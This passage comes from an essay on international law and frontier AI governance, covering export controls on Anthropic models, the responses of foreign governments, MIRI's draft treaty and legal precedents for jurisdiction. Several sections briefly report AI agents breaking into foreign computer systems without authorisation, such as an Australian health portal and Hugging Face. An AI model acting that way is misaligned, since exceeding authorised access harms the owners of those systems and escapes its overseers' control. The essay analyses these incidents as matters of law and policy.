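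On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable then became publicly available again. But Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) states that restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States, and Anthropic announced only that it could release Mythos to American organisations. Since the licence requirement had ended, any remaining limit presumably came from an understanding between Anthropic and the government.

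### How foreign governments responded

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the security risk a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was a trusted partner and needed technological sovereignty, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

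The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, that week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the meeting that safe access to the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides (The National, 2026). Diplomats described talks about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

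After the G7 summit in Evian, Macron announced that a group of democracies would work on common standards for frontier models and ministers would meet in September to finalise the plan (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). The summit avoided the harder question of how other countries may regulate the use of American and Chinese models on their own territory, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026).

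Britain was more reserved. The government's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. When a member of the House of Lords asked on 16 June whether the government had sought assurances that the ban would end, the minister replied that "it is not for me to talk about" American export control decisions (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

These governments complained about being shut out and asked for access again. They did not accuse the United States of breaking international law, but this is weak evidence of acquiescence. Losing the models hurt European interests, but a state ordinarily has no right to another country's products, so these governments had few legal rights to preserve by protesting. Their requests for trusted-partner status do suggest that they assumed the United States had the power to decide who got access.

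The suspension gave them a practical reason to depend less on American companies. Bitter (2026) observed in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the other G7 members meant to cooperate with the United States while seeking independence from it.

### Voluntary rules in the United States

The suspension departed sharply from the administration's promise to leave AI companies alone. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to define a "covered frontier model" through classified tests and to write a voluntary framework for such models. Developers that join may give the government access for 30 days before release, but the order does not require anyone to seek approval. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of access, according to Slaughter and May, and the White House shortened the period after companies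 objected.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The companies promised internal controls during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The one-page text leaves open whether these promises should become law.

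Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Their report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by early February 2027.

None of these measures claims authority over foreign developers. They depend on the companies' consent and the government's ordinary domestic power. But the companies had a strong reason to volunteer, because they had just seen the Commerce Department shut down two models in one evening.

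### China's proposals and the United Nations

China has presented itself as the defender of countries that American controls shut out. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

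In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules or license a model. One is a scientific panel of 40 independent experts, set up to summarise research on AI without prescribing policy or covering military uses. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and has meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

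The United States objected even to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. The following February the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members, while 117 states voted in favour. These votes show broad support for a common forum, but they are little evidence of what a state may regulate by itself.

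China's position fits its interests, since a right for everyone to develop AI would be an argument against American chip controls. China made a similar complaint in July 2026, when American officials suggested sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly distilling American models. Its commerce ministry said the threats had no legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

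### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments published almost the same text, but the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and expected the exchange in November (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Mint reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it.

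Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the United States and China now had an AI dialogue and were setting up the channel for it. He expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report on his speech, mentions no completed round of talks.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. One such incident might be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in the other country. Each state would have to warn the other but would gain no say over the other's models. That makes the arrangement easier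 to accept than a licence, but less useful as evidence of a right to govern AI.

### Australia as an affected state

VOA reported that Australia said an agent built by the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Australia's inquiry rests on effects within its territory, the same basis for jurisdiction that Turkey relied on in the *Lotus* case almost a century earlier. Australia's criminal code covers many computer offences committed abroad when the result occurs in Australia.

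Few governments would dispute Australia's right to investigate a break-in to its own computers, but applying Australian law to an AI agent is harder. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and an agent may break in without any employee having planned it. Australian police also cannot search OpenAI's offices in California. They would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities, unless they could act against its business in Australia.

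Australia has no simple claim against the United States under international law either. No treaty makes governments responsible for their AI companies in the way that the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for their space companies. Australia would have to show that the American government had itself broken a duty, for example by knowingly allowing the harm.

### Own law or a general right?

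Governments have justified nearly all these measures under their own laws. Lutnick cited American export law, and the EU passed its act to protect people and trade within its own market. Neither claimed that every state has a corresponding power over frontier AI.

The nearest thing to a shared right is the security exception in world trade law, which lets each member take certain measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The United States maintains that only the member invoking the exception can judge when it applies. But the exception only excuses breaches of trade commitments. It does not give BIS authority over a factory in Taiwan, so it cannot provide the legal basis that the foreign direct product rule lacks.

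China claims that every country has a right to develop AI, a right that would limit control by other countries. When China wanted control over foreign-made goods containing its rare earths, it relied on its own export law, as the United States had done with chips.

In 1945, the United States invited other governments to copy its claim to the continental shelf. In 2025, when China copied the American method of controlling foreign-made goods, the US government called it a power grab. When a state objects to others applying a rule that it applies itself, it gives them little reason to think it regards the rule as law.

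## Whether a claim over frontier AI could follow the same path

No government has claimed a general right to govern frontier AI, but one still could. It could license its own developers, control AI chips wherever they go, set safety rules for anyone who sells in its market, or assert a right to stop dangerous development in another state. Foreign governments would have to accept very different things under each option, so some could become international law much more easily than others.

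Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, draws lessons for AI from the South China Sea, where China ignored a ruling against its claims, and concludes that power increasingly counts for more than rules. Claims that other states accepted, above all the one to the continental shelf, give a better idea of what a successful AI claim would need, because China's neighbours still resist its claims.

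### Four possible claims

| Possible claim | Nearest earlier case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| License one's own developers | US seabed licences, 1980 | Developers work on the state's own territory, so the licence needs no recognition abroad |
| Control chips wherever they go | US protection of fur seals at sea, 1886 | The seals were on the high seas, while exported chips are on another state's territory |
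| Make market access depend on safety rules | US double-hull rule, 1990 | An inspector can see a hull in port, but a model can do harm before anyone sells it |
| Stop dangerous development in another state | Canada's seizure of the *Estai*, 1995 | The trawler was on the high seas, while a data centre stands on a state's land |

Government licensing of domestic AI developers is becoming common. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that the United States in effect has a licensing system, because officials use export controls to decide who may use which American models. He adds that China is moving the same way, by requiring its most capable models to stay closed and limiting them to approved users. These measures add little to international law, because each government is using an undisputed power over its own companies. They would matter more if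 governments came to regard licensing as an obligation to one another.

Chip controls, like the American claim to fur seals, rest on the idea that a state keeps authority over a thing that originated there even after it has left. Arbitrators rejected this idea for seals in 1893. It is even harder to defend for chips in a foreign data centre, but the United States has a practical advantage it lacked with seals, because buyers will also want its next generation of chips.

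Conditions on market access have the best chance of producing a common standard. A developer that wants to sell in several large markets has good reason to build to the strictest rules, as shipowners did with double hulls. But these conditions don't cover unreleased models. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem in EJIL: Talk!, lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including one involving an early version of Anthropic's Claude. The conditions also work poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, because states have no equivalent of a port where they can stop them.

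Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor near Baghdad is a closer precedent than the *Estai* for a right to stop AI development abroad, and a less encouraging one. Israel said that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. A state that claimed a right to destroy data centres would need other governments to accept an argument they rejected when Israel made it about nuclear weapons.

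### A proclamation on large training runs

Suppose the United States proclaims that nobody anywhere may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule, without its approval. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and might manage 40 per cent of that during a long training run. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips about 29 days. The rule would therefore affect only companies and governments with very large data centres, which would make it look modest.

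The president would probably give reasons, as Truman did: a dangerous model can harm people far from where its developer trained it, the chips depend on American technology, and American agencies have experience in testing such models. Truman's reasons worked because any coastal state could repeat them. Of the reasons for a claim over AI, only the one about harm is open to every state. A state without a chip industry gains nothing from the argument about technology.

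China could respond by proclaiming the same rule, and laboratories in China and the United States would then each need the other government's approval. The shelf claim could spread because each state claimed the shelf off its own coast, so the claims overlapped only at the boundaries. A right to approve training runs anywhere would cover the same runs for every state that claimed it, so if ten states did, each could veto every large model in the world.

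Governments that have large data centres or want to build them, such as France, Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, would have to react quickly, because their silence could count as acquiescence. Many would probably object to the principle while asking for an exemption. Most other countries could stay silent without being taken to accept the rule, since they have no data centres it would affect.

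The likely result is a narrower rule under which each state approves the training runs on its own territory and respects the approvals of the others, as the United States and its partners agreed to do with seabed licences in 1984. The claimant would have helped to establish that large training runs need a government's approval, but not that runs in other countries need the claimant's approval.

### Enforcing the approval rule

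The United States could refuse chips to any company that trained a large model without approval. It could also close its market to the model and forbid American cloud providers and engineers to help. But it would need the host government's consent to send inspectors into a foreign data centre.

These measures would work best against allies, which depend most on American chips, and least well against China, which makes some of its own and is the country an American president would most want to restrain. Allies would soon stop supporting a rule that bound them but not China.

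Washington would also need help from smaller countries. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The Netherlands could ask for a say in approvals in return for its cooperation, much as Canada traded its support on straits for its Arctic article. But such cooperation can be expensive. Turner's *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (2026) reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, after the government intervened on national security grounds.

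### Drafts of a treaty

Governments that wanted to write such a rule into a treaty could start from a full draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and to require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted amount, so the ban would have covered it.

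Under MIRI's draft, every monitored run would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. This is close to the power in the imagined proclamation, except that two states would hold it and every member would have agreed to it. Members would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would restrict research into better training methods because these let a developer do more with fewer chips.

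*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contains a milder proposal that would allow development above a computing threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would check the models, the developer's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Either treaty would bind only its members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the models for MIRI's draft, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. To deal with outsiders, Article XII of the draft would authorise members to act against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort or in an emergency, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

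This is the legally weakest part of the draft, because two states cannot give each other permission to attack a third. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for lawful military action, but that chapter gives the power to the Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

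The Security Council could lawfully bind outsiders. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, whether or not those states had joined the relevant treaties. If the United States and China agreed, and Russia, France and Britain did not use their vetoes, the Council could impose a similar duty to control large training runs with nine votes. This would be much faster than waiting for custom to form. But fifteen states would be making law for everyone, which many governments complained about in 2004.

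Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their agreement. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 fits an early stage of this plan, though neither government has adopted the plan.

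### Reasons for optimism

The number of organisations to regulate is still small. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* lists three American laboratories that account for most frontier training, along with six comparable Chinese companies. It argues that a rule written now might hold, whereas American tariffs and export controls came too late. The list is debatable because it omits Meta and xAI, but regulators would still have far fewer companies to monitor than the number of boats that fishing inspectors do.

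The two main governments, the United States and China, may also share an interest in restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they hold that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

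The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* describes a problem for both companies and countries. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose its lead. Both states could be better off if both stopped, but each could still prefer to continue if it doubted that the other would stop. Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint therefore depends on their case for verification also being right.

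A claimant could also point to actual harm. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and in September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the industry's own warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, so he knows how governments make such claims. More than 300 prominent people, including former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as individuals, so it is not state practice unless governments act on it.

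### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

The best legal argument for controlling frontier AI is an old rule against harming neighbouring states. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes into Washington state and damaged crops and trees. In 1941 arbitrators held that a state may not let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence is clear and convincing. They also set operating rules for the smelter, which they could do because Canada and the United States had asked them to.

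In 1949, the International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly, saying that states may not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from doing significant harm to the climate. According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025), in practice this requires states to regulate private companies.

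The duty is less certain online. In *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, Okwori (2026) writes that states now commonly accept that the duty covers cyberattacks but still dispute whether it is binding in that context. Israel, Canada and Britain call it voluntary. Okwori argues that the duty should require states to monitor their networks. Without that requirement, a government that is responsible only for the attacks it knows about has a reason not to look for them.

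Some lawyers think states already have a legal duty to regulate the most dangerous AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious and irreversible harm. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, makes a similar human rights argument in an interview with the newspaper Sonntagsblatt (*KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*), saying that states have to reduce massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear.

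The argument from the right to life is stronger than the one from the precautionary principle. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so they are often hard to apply when harm crosses a border. But a catastrophe that threatened everyone would also threaten the state's own population, and its duty to them would be enough to support the argument. The precautionary principle has less settled legal standing. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law, and the chamber was considering environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues themselves note that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

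Even if this duty exists, it falls on the state where the developer works. If that state neglects it, other states can complain and may be able to claim compensation, but they do not gain the power to license its developers. The *Corfu Channel* case illustrates this limit. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the Court held unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

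The duty therefore supports a different rule from the one in the imagined proclamation. States might come to accept that each must authorise and supervise large training runs on its own territory, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to do with space companies. Every state could apply that rule without taking power from another.

### Data centres are on someone's territory

When Truman claimed the continental shelf in 1945, the law on the shelf was unsettled, and no foreign government lost authority over land it already governed. By contrast, France has clear legal authority over a data centre on its territory, and an American approval requirement would take part of that authority away.

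Under *Lotus*, the United States could write such a rule but not enforce it in France without French consent. It would also have to respect the principle of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. Just Security cites using AI to influence elections or attack critical sectors as examples of what the principle prohibits. A state is presumably free to decide whether to allow AI research on its territory, unless it has accepted a treaty on the subject.

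Sabotaging a foreign training run would therefore be hard to justify, but refusing to sell chips would be easier to defend. In 1986 the International Court held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary principle of non-intervention, even though it ruled against the United States on most other points. A claimant could lawfully put considerable economic pressure on other states, as long as it complied with its trade agreements. But a government that gives in may only want the chips, so its compliance is weak evidence that it believes the rule is law.

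### China's probable objection

China would almost certainly refuse to ask for American approval. It has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Browne thinks China would see even a negotiated limit on powerful models as containment.

Some Americans hold nearly the opposite view of China's intentions. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argue that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it plans to cheat while the United States obeys. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises. These accounts differ on whether China would sign a treaty, but neither includes a reason for China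 to accept a licence from Washington. A more hopeful sign is that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, spoke in September of a growing need for cooperation.

China's objection would weigh heavily because China is one of the two states that the rule would affect most. If it objected from the start, there would probably be no general practice. If a rule formed anyway, China, which is America's main competitor, could claim an exemption as a persistent objector.

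The United States has the best means of enforcing such a claim, but under Trump it may be no keener to make one. He has warned that regulation would help China overtake American companies, and he rejected calls for international cooperation on AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September.

### Secret training and ageing thresholds

Customary law forms from conduct that other states can observe. Claims at sea were visible in charts, decrees and the arrest of trawlers. But AI companies treat the details of their training as trade secrets, and governments may classify their tests of AI models. If a government quietly refuses to approve a model, other states cannot respond, so their silence is not evidence that they accept the claim. They also cannot tell whether a rival has stopped large training runs or is hiding them.

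Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. But they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because methods for checking chips remotely are immature. Customary law does not require states to grant this access, so the state practice needed to form a custom may have to begin with a treaty.

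The threshold is also a problem because lawmakers use computation as a proxy for danger. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes how a rule fails when technology changes and its proxy stops working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer could do with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations after three years what once took 10<sup>26</sup>. Over thirteen years, the time between Truman's proclamation and the Continental Shelf Convention, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million. The trend may well end sooner, but a fixed number would be out of date long before thirteen years had passed.

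A fixed depth for the continental shelf would also have become outdated as drills improved. MIRI's proposal would let a technical body revise the thresholds, and the body's director could make emergency changes for thirty days. Customary law has no such body. It could support a general principle that states must supervise dangerous AI training, but a treaty or an agency would have to set the thresholds.

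### Agents that cross borders

A claim about AI agents that act across borders would fit the earlier cases better. If a foreign AI agent broke into a state's computers, the state could object to what happened on its own territory without claiming any power over foreign laboratories, just as the United States objected to fumes from the Trail smelter.

Existing law covers only part of the problem. According to EJIL: Talk!, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with functions that belong to its government. Lawyers have not settled whether a violation requires intent, so Van Benthem asks what follows if a state's defensive AI attacks another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that the acts of a private company's AI agent are not directly attributable to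 a state, and that states usually answer only for harm they could foresee. It describes the host state's duty to take care as "arguably" part of international law.

A government could try to fill this gap by claiming that when a foreign AI agent has entered a state's computer systems, that state is entitled to prompt notice, the relevant records, and action by the agent's home state. Any country could make the same claim and would owe the same duties in return. No one would lose a lawful freedom, since companies have no right to break into foreign computers. The great powers would probably insist on excluding their own intelligence operations, as the United States insisted on exempting warships from the Arctic article.

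Governments have already taken a small step in this direction. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, expects global regulation to take years and thinks emergency measures such as the US-China channel may be the minimum countries can agree on. The Indian Express also considers incident reporting the most feasible form of cooperation. If many states began to notify one another of such incidents and said they were obliged to, the practice could become customary law without anyone having to count calculations.

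### Data centres in orbit

Space is the one place where AI could run physically beyond national jurisdiction. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. At the speed assumed earlier, a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so frontier training in orbit is still far off.

An orbiting data centre would have no territorial state to object to outside control, but the state that registered the satellite would still have jurisdiction over it. Other states could not claim a veto merely because the satellite passes over them. Equatorial states made a similar claim over the geostationary orbit above their territory, and it failed.

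The risk is that companies would register their satellites in lenient states, as shipowners often do with ships. Other governments could respond by refusing to sell chips or launches for satellites from states with weak rules, or by barring their services. Such conditions on market access would be easier to defend than a claim to control the satellites themselves.

### Rules made by two states

Nearly all of these proposals leave the main decisions to the few countries with frontier developers. MIRI's Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects political reality and that a small council can react faster. They expect other countries to join as they come to understand the risks, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a possible threat.

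This would mean asking some 190 states to give up a technology under rules they could not vote on. Their access to AI would also depend on two governments that could withdraw it. If only states with AI developers count as specially affected, those two governments could also claim most of the influence over any customary rule. That reading is hard to defend because harm from AI could reach every country. A commentary in Singapore Law Watch warns that a few may capture the benefits of AI while the risks spread to many.

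The present situation is not fair to the excluded states either. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because their developers used data from rich countries. Without common rules, a handful of companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear. Kenya's government might reasonably prefer an agreement between the United States and China to no agreement, and still object to having no part in it.

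Vöneky suggests the Antarctic Treaty as a model, because its members share a purpose and allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. Twelve states signed it in 1959, and other states could gain a vote only by doing substantial research in Antarctica. From 1983 Malaysia led complaints at the UN that it was an exclusive club. A similar condition for AI would be worse, since a country would have to build frontier models to gain a say in limiting them.

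The International Seabed Authority is a better starting point, because groups of states with different interests can each block decisions in its Council. An AI body could give similar power to states with frontier developers, states that make chips and chipmaking machinery, and states that have neither. The United States and China would probably resist sharing their veto, but they would need help from the Netherlands and Taiwan to control the chips, and support from other countries to make the rule law for everyone.
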